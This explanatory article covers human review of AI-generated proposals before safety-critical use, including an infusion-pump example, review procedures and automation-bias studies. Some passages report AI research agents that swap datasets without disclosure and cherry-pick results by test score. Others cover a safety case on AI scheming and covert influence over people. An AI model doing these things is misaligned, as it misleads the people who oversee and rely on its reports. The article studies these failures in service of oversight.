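# Human vetting of AI-generated solutions before use in safety-critical settings

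## What does it mean to vet an AI-generated solution?

*Vetting* an AI-generated solution means all the checking and approval that people carry out before the *deployment decision*, which is the decision to put the solution into use where it can affect people or equipment. A *proposal* is any AI output that someone may put into use, such as a change to a program's code, an engineering design, a safety analysis or a recommended treatment. People can try a new program on a laboratory bench without a deployment decision, but installing it on devices in a hospital ward requires one. Vetting matters most where a system or task is *safety-critical*, meaning that its failure could cause death, serious injury or major damage, as with an airliner's flight controls.

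AI systems already draft a good deal of work that people then have to check. According to Google's *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026), 75% of the company's new code was "AI-generated and approved by engineers" in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. Most of that code could not hurt anyone directly. Reactor licensing bears more directly on safety, and the US Department of Energy (2026) reported that an AI tool had turned a reactor's preliminary safety analysis into 208 pages of licensing material in one day, a job that usually takes a team four to six weeks.

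### A hypothetical case: the infusion pump

An infusion pump delivers fluids such as drugs or nutrients into a patient at the rate that a nurse or another trained user enters. Suppose a pump sometimes registers one keystroke as two, so that a nurse enters 10 millilitres an hour and the pump registers 100. Engineers call this fault key bounce. The figures come from the US Food and Drug Administration's *Examples of Reported Infusion Pump Problems*. The manufacturer gives the problem to an AI agent, a system that works through a task in many steps, reading code, editing it and running tests. The agent proposes changing the dosing software so that, after each keystroke, the pump ignores the same key for half a second.

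The bounce disappears, but a nurse who wants 100 millilitres an hour and taps the zero twice quickly now gets 10. Unless the nurse notices the missing digit on the screen, the patient receives a tenth of the intended dose.

The agent and its change are hypothetical, but pump software has a long record of faults. From 2005 through 2009, the FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving infusion pumps, and manufacturers conducted 87 recalls, 14 of them in the most serious class, according to FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* (2010). User error explained some of the events, but the agency traced many others to the design and engineering of the devices.

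Repairs can introduce new faults. In February 2026 the FDA put a correction to Fresenius Kabi's Ivenix pump in its most serious recall class, and hospitals received instructions to install software version 5.10.2, as Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA flags critical software issue in infusion pumps* describes. That version had a new defect that could make the pump report a false battery level and then shut down unless someone plugged it in, according to the FDA's *Infusion Pump Correction*. As of 30 April, Fresenius Kabi had reported no serious injuries or deaths from the defect. The FDA's notice does not connect the defect with AI, but whoever writes the code, a repair is a new proposal that an earlier approval does not cover.

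### Verification and validation

Checking the agent's change requires a *specification*, a precise statement of what a proposal must and must not do. For the pump, it might require that one press registers as one digit, and that the pump warns the nurse before it starts a dose outside the hospital's limits. In April 2026, ICU Medical began a recall of 13,613 Plum Solo pumps because they can, under certain conditions, start a delivery without that warning. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Plum Solo Precision IV Pump* (2026) gives the cause as a software design change, though the agency may still revise that finding.

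*Verification* means checking that a proposal meets its stated requirements, and *validation* means checking that those requirements are the right ones for the real use. In its handbook for systems engineers, NASA asks "Was the end product realized right?" for verification and "Was the right end product realized?" for validation. The software engineer Barry Boehm suggested a similar pair in 1984, according to GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*.

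If the manufacturer had written the half-second rule into the specification, the agent's change would pass verification. An engineer would send pairs of signals through the keypad, and the pump would register one digit each time, as required. The mistake would be in the requirement, so more tests of the same kind would not reveal it. Validation probably would, because a nurse in a hurry will sooner or later type 100. According to NASA's handbook, engineers and technicians usually run verification tests in a controlled environment, while validation calls for realistic conditions and typical users.

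Validation can also start before there is any code. For example, a nurse who read the half-second rule on paper might object to it immediately. In a presentation to a systems-engineering symposium, Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011) apply validation first to the requirements, checking whether they represent what the customer needs, and then to the product as representative operators use it.

Checking only the calculation misses some faults. The FDA described pump screens that did not make clear whether to enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms. If someone enters pounds where the software expects kilograms, the pump can calculate a weight-based dose correctly from that number and still deliver 2.2 times the right amount.

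Testing is one of several ways to verify software. FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* also lists code analysis, inspections of code and documents, and walkthroughs, in which colleagues go through the work together.

### Sign-off and independence

*Sign-off* is a named person's recorded approval of a proposal, for which that person is accountable. At the pump manufacturer, it could be a dated entry in which the head of software safety accepts one numbered version of the program, based on attached test results. NASA separates the approval from the work that supports it. In what the agency calls certification, engineers give the evidence to an authority, which decides whether the design is fit to fly.

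It is easy to record approval of a solution after little or no checking, which is called *nominal review*. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that organisations can keep human oversight on paper while losing the capacity to scrutinise what a machine recommends. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, go further and call the approval of AI-written work "meaningless" if the approver does not understand it. A hospital pharmacist can usefully reject a dose that is ten times too high without understanding the pump's code, so this strong standard fits better where the approver is the last person able to notice a fault inside the code.

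*Independence* means that the checkers are separate from whoever produced the proposal and have their own tools, evidence and incentives. If the engineer who instructed the agent alone approves its change, a misunderstanding in the instructions will probably go unnoticed. If the agent also wrote the tests, they may rely on the same assumption that nobody presses zero twice within half a second. A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary has no separate evidence, and one whose bonus depends on the release date has a reason to check less carefully.

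Practice varies widely on who does the vetting. According to NASA's handbook, the developer of a product often performs the verification, with the customer and the end user taking part. Bodkin and colleagues would require auditors to recuse themselves from any work in which they had a meaningful role. In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Wang and two colleagues at Anthropic (2026) set a looser goal, that most changes to the company's coding tool should need at most one person, who can be the author. The team also uses automated checks and can withdraw a bad change quickly, an option that a pump manufacturer can rely on much less.

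### Outputs, models and running systems

Vetting checks a single proposal, whereas evaluating an AI model measures how it performs over many tasks, often on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with known answers or tests. SWE-bench gives a model real bug reports from software projects and counts how many of its fixes pass the projects' own tests. A high score is a reason to expect fewer bad proposals, but it cannot show whether the change now waiting for approval is one of them. The Department of Energy's reactor project plans to do both kinds of check. A reviewing agent would compare each AI-generated document with the nuclear regulator's guidance, and a separate scoring scheme would grade the drafting tool.

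Kasneci and Kasneci argue that a deployment's safety depends on the whole arrangement around the model, including the people, permissions and other software, so a good model is not enough by itself. An agent could propose the same half-second rule to two manufacturers, and only the one that tried the rule with nurses would be likely to stop it.

Vetting also differs from supervising a system that is already running. A safety engineer who decides whether a pump's new software should reach the ward is vetting it, whereas a nurse who hears the pump's alarm months later and switches it off is supervising. Writers on autonomous weapons make a similar distinction between a human "in the loop", who must start an action, and a human "on the loop", who can only abort one.

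Supervision can make up for weak vetting where people notice mistakes quickly and can easily undo them. Wang's team releases changes to Anthropic's own staff first, then to the public in stages, and can switch off a faulty feature. Hospital devices take longer to fix. When Fresenius Kabi warned its customers about the battery defect on 30 April, it did not expect to have corrected software until July. In the meantime, hospitals had to keep the pumps plugged in and plan every patient transfer around access to mains power.

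### The arithmetic of escaped errors

How much protection a check gives depends partly on its *detection rate*, the share of faulty proposals that it catches. If ten of the agent's changes are faulty and reviewers stop eight, the detection rate is 80%. The number of dangerous proposals that get through is then a simple product:

escaped errors = proposals × share that are dangerous × (1 − detection rate)

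Suppose the pump manufacturer's agent makes 1,000 proposals a year, of which 1%, or ten, are dangerous. Reviewers catch eight and miss two. If the agent makes 10,000 proposals a year and 1% are still dangerous, equally good reviewers will miss 20.

| Proposals a year | Share dangerous | Detection rate | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 80% | 2 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 80% | 20 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 80% | 2 |
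| 10,000 | 1% | 98% | 2 |

The number of faulty proposals that pass review depends on how many proposals the agent makes, how often it errs, and what share of its errors reviewers miss, so a detection rate alone is not enough to judge whether a check is adequate. To offset a tenfold rise in proposals, the manufacturer needs an agent that errs a tenth as often or reviewers who miss a tenth as large a share of errors. For reviewers who catch 80% of errors, the second option means catching 98%, which cuts the share they miss from 20% to 2%.

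These figures are averages. If errors occur and escape independently, a manufacturer that averages two escapes a year will still have none in about one year out of seven, and could easily mistake luck for a sound process. The figures also count errors, not injuries. Some escaped errors are never triggered, while a single error installed on thousands of pumps could harm many patients.

A detection rate also means little without knowing which faults it was measured on. When Anthropic looked back at bugs that had caused incidents on its claude.ai website, it found that an automated review by Claude could have stopped about one in three. Every one of those bugs had already got past the company's engineers. The same reviewer might do much better on ordinary bugs, or it might find bugs that people already catch.

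A check can also wrongly flag a sound proposal as faulty, which is called a *false alarm*. For example, a reviewer might reject a harmless change to the colour of the pump's screen. If 990 of 1,000 proposals are sound, a check that wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones produces about 50 false alarms in addition to the eight faulty proposals it catches, and someone has to look into all 58 or so. The detection rate should be read together with the false-alarm rate, because a check could detect 100% of faulty proposals by rejecting everything.

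### What supporters expect, and two difficulties

Supporters of a human check expect it to keep most of the machine's speed while leaving judgement, and responsibility, with people who know the field. The Department of Energy describes its approach to reactor documents as "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate". Kasneci and Kasneci want the AI only to propose actions, with the authority to act held outside it. They would let low-risk actions go ahead automatically, ask a person to confirm medium-risk ones with the evidence in view, and require independent verification for high-risk ones.

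All of this assumes that the expert can check the solution. Even with a single, simple proposal, the expert may miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion against other evidence or to overlook what it did not flag. There may also be too many proposals to check. According to Wang, the number of changes that land each day in Anthropic's main code repository rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. A proposal, or the system it alters, may also be too complex for a reviewer to follow even with unlimited time. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic has said nobody keeps a complete mental model of the code behind its coding tool. Bodkin and colleagues expect volume to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand.

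## What does a thorough review involve, step by step?

A thorough review of the infusion-pump change could take nine steps, each producing something that another person can inspect. The steps combine practices from aviation, spaceflight and nuclear engineering, and no single standard sets out this sequence. People in those fields checked each other's safety-critical work for decades before AI systems drafted any of it.

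| Step | What goes in | Who does it | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Record the origin | The agent's log, instructions and settings | The engineer who ran the agent | A history of the change |
| 2. Rank the hazard | The change and the pump's known hazards | A safety engineer and a clinician | A severity level, which sets the depth of the later steps |
| 3. Check the requirements | The written requirements and observations of nurses at work | Nurses, a pharmacist and a systems engineer | Corrected requirements |
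| 4. Trace the requirements | Requirements, code and tests | A software engineer who did not run the agent | A map of links, with a list of gaps |
| 5. Rerun the results | The exact version of the code, the agent's tests and its log | A test engineer | Fresh results to set beside the agent's |
| 6. Write new tests | The corrected requirements only | Testers who have not seen the agent's code or tests | A separate set of results |
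| 7. Search for failure modes | The whole pump design and all earlier findings | Safety engineers and a nurse | A list of objections, answered or open |
| 8. Plan the release | The open risks and the previous software version | The service team and a pilot hospital | A schedule, stopping rules and a tested way back |
| 9. Sign off | All of the above | The head of software safety | A dated approval or refusal |

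A small manufacturer might give several of these jobs to one person, but whoever ran the agent should not also do steps 4 to 7.

### Where the change came from and how much harm it could do

The record of origin lists the AI model and its version, the instructions the engineer gave it, the files it read, the tools it ran and any edits people made afterwards. Reviewers can use it to find errors that don't show in the finished code, such as an agent working from the manual for an older pump.

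The review record should also include the AI tool's settings. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) at Idaho National Laboratory varied the settings of an AI tool that drafts nuclear safety documents. One setting controls how closely a passage in the reference files must match the request before the tool uses it. With this threshold at 20%, the tool added plausible but generic nuclear plant features that had no clear basis in the project's documents. At 60% to 80%, it kept to the expected outline. These were qualitative impressions of one section of text, but a reviewer who knew that the threshold was low would have a reason to look for generic filler.

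The record also shows which tools' output people still have to check. Aviation engineers decide this through *tool qualification* under a standard called DO-330, which means showing that a tool does a stated job reliably enough for engineers to drop the check it replaces. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program that searches code for errors mathematically, lists what qualification requires: a document stating the tool's intended behaviour and the limits of its coverage, a plan for verifying the tool, a process for reporting and resolving anomalies, and controls that keep engineers on the qualified version. Until the program is qualified, it is only "a development aid whose outputs require independent checking".

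According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026), a modified tool must be requalified, with an analysis of which earlier evidence still holds. If only the tool's environment changes, the applicant must show that the new environment is equivalent to the old one. An AI coding agent whose underlying model changes every few months would struggle to stay qualified under these rules. The pump manufacturer can still use the agent, but it should treat everything the agent produces as unverified, including the tests.

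Reviewers rank the hazard to decide how much of this effort a change needs. DO-178C, the main document that aviation authorities use when they approve airborne software, has five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. Flight-control software is typically level A (Umer, 2025, *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development*). At that level engineers must meet 71 objectives, 30 of them *with independence*, which for verification means that someone other than the author of an item checks it. Level D has 26 objectives, only two with independence, and level E has no objectives. Engineers can choose how to meet the objectives.

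Pump software falls under a separate medical standard, but the same reasoning applies. The agent's change may be four lines long, and an engineer could easily file it as a keypad fix. If a patient depends on the pump for a drug that maintains blood pressure, receiving only a tenth of the dose could be fatal, so the change belongs at the highest level.

### Checking the requirements and tracing them

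Engineers working to DO-178C check the requirements before they check the code. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) reproduces the DO-178C objectives for high-level requirements. These requirements must comply with those of the wider system, be accurate and consistent, suit the computer that will run the software, be verifiable and traceable, and follow the project's standards. Any algorithms must also be accurate.

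"The pump shall ignore accidental repeats" fails this check because a tester cannot tell which repeats are accidental. Suppose measurements show that a bouncing key settles within 20 milliseconds, while the fastest nurses tap a key twice 150 milliseconds apart. The team could require that two signals from one key count as one press if they are less than 30 milliseconds apart, and as two if they are more than 100 milliseconds apart. The agent's half-second rule fails this requirement. Engineers can go further and write requirements precisely enough for mathematical proof, but a tester can already measure whether the pump meets this one.

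The figure of 150 milliseconds has to come from watching nurses, because most of these objectives only compare a requirement with other documents.

Tracing then links each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that exercise it. Zietsman explains that at level A the links must run in both directions through the system requirements, two levels of software requirements and the source code. Following the links forwards reveals any requirement that nobody implemented or tested, and following them backwards reveals *extraneous code*, which no requirement calls for. A certification authority treats this as a fault even if the code works correctly.

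Tracing backward is especially useful with AI agents, which may change more than the engineer asked. An agent fixing the pump's keypad might also alter how the software rounds fractions of a millilitre. Every keypad test would pass, but a reviewer who asked which requirement the new rounding served would find none. Tracing cannot reveal a requirement that nobody wrote down. If the documents never mention fast double taps, all the links can be in place and the pump will still drop the zero.

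### Rerunning the results, and why reviewers need the work records

If the agent reports that all its tests passed, a test engineer installs the exact version under review on a clean machine and reruns the tests. This catches results from an earlier version, skipped tests and results the agent never obtained.

Rerunning the tests does not show what the agent tried and discarded. Suppose the agent tested twelve delays on a simulated keypad and kept half a second, the only one that passed every test. The rerun would pass too. But a reviewer who read the log would see that the agent chose the delay using a simulator with an unusually noisy key, without input from any nurse.

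Evidence that such records help comes from research on AI systems that run machine-learning experiments and write papers about them. In *The more you automate, the less you see*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested two of these systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Both sometimes replaced the supplied data with a smaller or artificial set without disclosing it in the paper. An earlier preprint with the same title (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) describes a run in which Agent Laboratory made its own dataset. The reason, faster training or prototyping, was recorded in its log, but the finished paper did not mention the swap.

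The systems also let final test results influence which experiments they reported, and a reader of the resulting paper would see only the score of the chosen experiment. To show this, the researchers reversed the test scores within sets of five candidate experiments, so that the candidate with the worst results in development had the best score on the final test. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that candidate before the reversal, but chose it in 49% of trials afterwards.

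Luo and colleagues then gave an AI auditor a balanced set of sound and faulty projects, with rules for spotting five kinds of fault. The auditor classified 53.7% of the projects correctly from the papers alone, and 81.5% when it also had the logs and code. Guessing would get about half right.

The size of that gain may not carry over to people reviewing pump software. The auditor was an AI classifier told what to look for, and the researchers planted all the examples of two kinds of fault and some of a third. Accuracy also mixes detection with false alarms. Luo and colleagues reported the two separately in the preprint, which covered four kinds of fault. The records raised the detection rate from 47% to 78.3% and lowered the share of sound projects wrongly flagged from 44.3% to 30%. The direction of the result is easier to trust than its size, since no reviewer, human or AI, can detect an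 undisclosed change of data from a paper that leaves no trace of it.

Records can also show that work is sound. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026), human reviewers re-examined 20 selected records that linked claims from AI-run research to evidence. They kept the automated verdict on 14. They found support for another five, previously unverifiable, after recovering records of the original runs. The sample is tiny, and some of the changes reflected the reviewers' interpretation as well as the new evidence.

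An agent's own account of its work may not match what it did, so *LEDGER* (2026) argues that an audit record must include the agent's observed actions, the files it produced and the checks it ran. For the pump, that means keeping the raw test output and every version of the code. These files may be too long for anyone to read in full, so Luo and colleagues suggest using AI to help search them.

### Tests by people who have not seen the code

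The testers in step 6 work from the corrected requirements and never open the agent's code or tests, so that they don't inherit the agent's assumptions. They might ask nurses wearing gloves to enter 100 as fast as they can, on a new keypad and on a worn one, and within minutes somebody would enter 10 instead.

Large projects sometimes give this work to a separate organisation, a practice called *independent verification and validation*. As *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) explains, the standard IEEE 1012 distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. In practice, the checkers form their own understanding of the problem, choose what to examine, and have a budget that the developers cannot cut. Analysts at NASA's programme for this work in Fairmont, West Virginia, ask whether a mission's software will do what it should, whether it will do anything it should not, and how it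 will respond under adverse conditions. The pump's agent had addressed only the first question, by stopping the bounce, and the lost zero falls under the second.

Separate people can still make the same mistakes. *Who Verifies the Builder?* cites an experiment by the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who found that programs written independently to the same specification tended to fail together. If two checks each miss 20% of faults and their misses are unrelated, only 4% of faults get past both. If they miss exactly the same faults, 20% get through and the second check adds nothing. An AI verifier may share weaknesses with the AI that wrote the code, so with these miss rates, having another copy of the same model write the pump's tests could let close to 20% of faults through.

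### Searching for failure modes and recording objections

The search for failure modes starts from possible harm, whereas steps 3 to 6 start from the requirements or the agent's own results. Engineers go through the pump part by part, asking how each could fail and what would happen to the patient.

Suppose the routine that handles the number keys also handles an arrow key that lowers the rate by 10 millilitres an hour. To go from 100 to 60, a nurse taps the arrow key four times in quick succession. The pump ignores the last three taps and stays at 90. The half-second rule, which gave the patient too little of the drug when the dose was typed, now gives too much. A reviewer who had thought only about typed doses would miss this.

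The team can put its findings into a *safety case*, a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The pump's safety case might include the claim that every deliberate press registers exactly once, along with the test results that support it. Reviewers attach each objection, called a *defeater*, to the point it undermines. For example, a reviewer might object that all the test users were engineers. The manufacturer then has to answer the objection, perhaps by testing with nurses, or record it as a remaining risk that a named person accepts.

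A review of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows what a serious challenge looks like. The case concerned an AI model rather than a single proposal, but it relied on a premise about human oversight that vetting proposals also relies on. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend). It reasoned that people under ordinary company oversight cannot cause severe harm, so to cause such harm under similar oversight, a misaligned AI would need the stealth of the most skilled humans and enough situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances). DeepMind's tests suggested that the model lacked the necessary abilities.

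*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that took about four person-months, with six people working roughly one day a week for three months. Each reviewer read the case alone and wrote down doubts before the group discussed it, so that nobody just adopted a colleague's view. The reviewers tried to show that the system was not safe, which counters safety case writers' tendency to look for confirmation. Two of them went through every element of the argument and criticised each other's work. The team then built "counter-cases", structured arguments that the conclusion did not follow.

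In one counter-case, the reviewers challenged DeepMind's reliance on oversight. They found that DeepMind had not specified who would review the AI's work, what authority those people would have or how quickly they could intervene. DeepMind's evidence that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm was little more than an analogy with human employees. The reviewers gave two counterexamples in which ordinary controls let through a bad change that no one had tried to hide. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed erroneous code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

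Barrett and colleagues added that AI systems work faster than employees, can produce more than people can realistically review, and may repeat one mistake across many copies. In DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time. The reviewers also found that nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness measured essentially the same ability, whether the model would notice that it had to edit a configuration file, so the results are much weaker evidence than those from eleven different tests would be.

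The two accidents are good evidence against the general premise, since one counterexample refutes a claim that something cannot happen. The accidents do not show that Gemini would cause severe harm, and the reviewers do not say that it would. The reviewers also judged the document as if it supported a decision to deploy the model, although they had only limited contact with DeepMind and could not establish whether the company had used it that way.

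A pump manufacturer could easily make a similar assumption, that the nurse will notice a wrong rate on the screen. A reviewer should ask which trial tested this, how often nurses noticed, and how busy they were at the time.

### Staged release and sign-off

Some faults will remain after all of this, so the team plans a release that limits how many patients a fault can reach. The new software might run on 20 pumps in one ward for two weeks, then throughout the hospital, and only later elsewhere. The plan specifies in advance what would stop the rollout, such as a single unexplained difference between the dose a nurse entered and the dose the pump delivered. It also covers how to return to the old version, which the service team rehearses by reinstalling it on a real pump. Returning to that version would bring back the key bounce, so the nurses need to know that.

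A pilot can reveal common problems but is likely to miss rare ones. If nurses make 50 entries a day on each of the 20 pumps, two weeks will produce 14,000 entries. A fault that appears once in 100,000 entries would have only about a 13% chance of showing up. Staging would still help against an error like CrowdStrike's, which was obvious as soon as the update reached customers' machines.

Sign-off comes before the first of these stages. The head of software safety receives the evidence, the list of open objections and the release plan, and must be free to refuse. Zietsman describes how DO-178C requires evidence to be adequate as well as present. It must support the particular claim it accompanies, survive review by someone who did not produce it, and agree with the project's other records. An instruction to "review outputs before accepting them" is insufficient because it includes no criteria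 and no procedure for outputs that fail.

The final check also catches the simple but dangerous mistake of approving a version that nobody tested. If an engineer goes back after the failure search and shortens the delay from 500 to 50 milliseconds, the pump has new software, and the team has to repeat the tests that the change affects. Software controls can block the installation of an unapproved version, but people still have to repeat the tests. Umer compared two aerospace projects and found that the one that worked in short cycles took much less effort per requirement overall but more effort for verification and validation, partly because the team repeated them in each cycle. An AI agent can produce another revision in minutes, so checking takes up an even larger share of the effort.

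### What experts found in AI-drafted nuclear documents

Experts reviewed long AI-written safety documents in two US nuclear projects, though neither project reported a review as full as the one above. In the Idaho case study, Sinha Roy and colleagues had an AI tool draft one chapter of a preliminary safety analysis. The chapter described the plant in general terms and summarized the argument for its safety. The analysis covered a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor in a real test facility designed for reactors producing up to 20 megawatts of heat. The tool was a pre-release Microsoft product that ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

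Nuclear safety analysts then read the chapter and commented on its scope, accuracy and presentation. They found a power figure of 600 megawatts, 30 times the facility's maximum. One analyst thought the model had taken it from larger reactors of the same general type. The chapter also described safety features from other kinds of reactor, such as control with boric acid and emergency core cooling. It left out important design figures, repeated itself, and included fragments of conversation between the AI agents that had written it.

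The project team found another error when it compared the tool with two newer chatbots on a single section. A design document limited leakage from the containment building to 5,500 cubic centimetres a second at a stated pressure. The tool wrote 10,500, a number that appeared in none of the sources. The sentence was plausible enough that a reader could easily accept it without checking the number against the design document. Both chatbots, running GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the correct limit. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes of this kind, but the safety analysts reviewed only the GPT-4o chapter.

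Some of the trouble arose because the team had written its instructions to the tool without the analysts' help, and because the tool could not read tables or images in the reference documents. A feature for checking the whole document for consistency was not working at the time.

Even so, the analysts estimated, without a timed comparison, that the draft could save about 50% of the time needed to write the full safety analysis. Sinha Roy and colleagues also had no finished chapter in the same format to compare the draft with, and they describe their expert-review method as labour-intensive and limited in objectivity.

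In March 2026, the Department of Energy reported that 208 pages produced in a day by an AI tool from the company Everstar showed "quality, rigor, and depth". An expert had checked them for accuracy, consistency, missing information and grammar. According to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), the pages made up one chapter of a licence application, and the expert considered them consistent with a "Revision 0" document, or first draft.

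The comparison between one day and a team's usual four to six weeks also overstates the time saved, because the day covers only generating the text. Experts had already written the source documents and the detailed instructions for each stage of drafting, and the published figures leave out the reviewer's time. At ten minutes a page, reading 208 pages carefully would take about 35 hours, most of a working week. The saving could still be large, but nobody can calculate it without the reviewer's actual hours.

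The tool also had difficulty distinguishing a safety limit from an operating range, a department spokesperson told Nuclear News. An operating range is the set of values at which staff normally run a reactor, while a safety limit is a boundary the reactor must not cross. Because both numbers may be genuine and appear in the source document, confirming that a figure has a source won't show whether the draft uses it for the right purpose. A reviewer needs to understand what the number is for to catch that mistake.

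The spokesperson said the draft had gaps because the documents behind it were preliminary, and described the tool's ability to point out missing or inconsistent information as an advantage. That ability would help a reviewer if the list of gaps was complete. Neither project reports planting known errors in its draft, which would have shown what share of the mistakes the experts caught.

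## How often do human reviewers catch the errors?

To count the errors that reviewers miss, researchers must already know where the errors are, so in most experiments they plant them. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can compare a doctor's answer with an established diagnosis.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

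| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still chose the wrong category more than half the time.

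The middle column measures reading with a correct suggestion, not unaided reading, so the drop combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. The radiologists may also have noticed more errors than the last column implies, because a radiologist who rejected a wrong suggestion and then picked a different wrong category counts as wrong.

In *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI and medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) points out further limits of the experiment. The researchers prepared the suggestions themselves instead of using a real AI. Twelve errors in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Sánchez concludes that the experiment shows radiologists are susceptible to bad advice, but not how large the effect is in routine screening.

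Experience protected readers better in a study of brain scans. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports that nine readers examined 20 scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, once with an AI's marks and once without. Some of the marks pointed to harmless features. Inexperienced readers called scans with such marks unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. The numbers are small, but the study compares aided and unaided readings, which the mammogram experiment does not.

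An AI's omissions can also mislead reviewers. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI marks. Among the cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the typical reader found 71% when working alone and 39% when working with the AI. The exact size of the drop is uncertain, because the study had only ten readers and the researchers had deliberately filled the set with AI errors. The result still matters for vetting, because a reviewer who looks only at what the AI has marked will miss everything it overlooked.

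### Doctors advised by language models

In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The researchers randomly chose half of the physicians and put deliberate errors into their advice on three of the six cases. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, this group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the other group 84.9%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases with the flawed advice and 90.5% without it.

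If those percentages cover all six cases, and both groups did equally well on the three where the advice had no errors, then physicians who received bad advice still named the right diagnosis in roughly 60% of the cases with errors, much better than the radiologists did. However, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, so some may have avoided the errors because they never read the advice.

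Doctors also make some of the same mistakes as the AI when they can't see its suggestions. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors carried out 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In a randomly chosen set of consultations, an AI assistant displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. In the rest, it ran unseen in the background. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they could not.

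The 17-point difference could be due to chance, but the 38.8% alone shows that the doctor also got many of the AI's failed cases wrong. Similarly, independently written programs tended to fail on the same inputs in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Reviewers miss such shared errors whether or not they defer to the AI.

The same doctors did better overall with the assistant. The three diagnoses they could submit included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. The comparison somewhat favours the AI because the unassisted doctors could not look anything up. At least one of the study's authors is also affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

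Reviewers can also make a good answer worse. Sánchez reports a trial in which 50 physicians, half of them with access to GPT-4, worked through difficult cases. Their median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that physicians might have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but did not test this. Dratsch's radiologists gave the wrong category to about a fifth of the mammograms that came with the right one. An organisation that records only the errors its reviewers catch will not know how many good proposals they make worse.

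### Whether an explanation helps

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviewers catch more errors when the AI explains its answer. The 101 American radiologists in the study each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one image. About a quarter worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three formats, with its mistakes left in.

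| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working without AI | Share of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses that radiologists also gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

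Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the AI's mistakes. The last column supports only the narrower claim that the list of five misled them. Radiologists repeated about as many wrong diagnoses after reading the reasoning as after seeing the answer alone. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop considering diagnoses that aren't on it.

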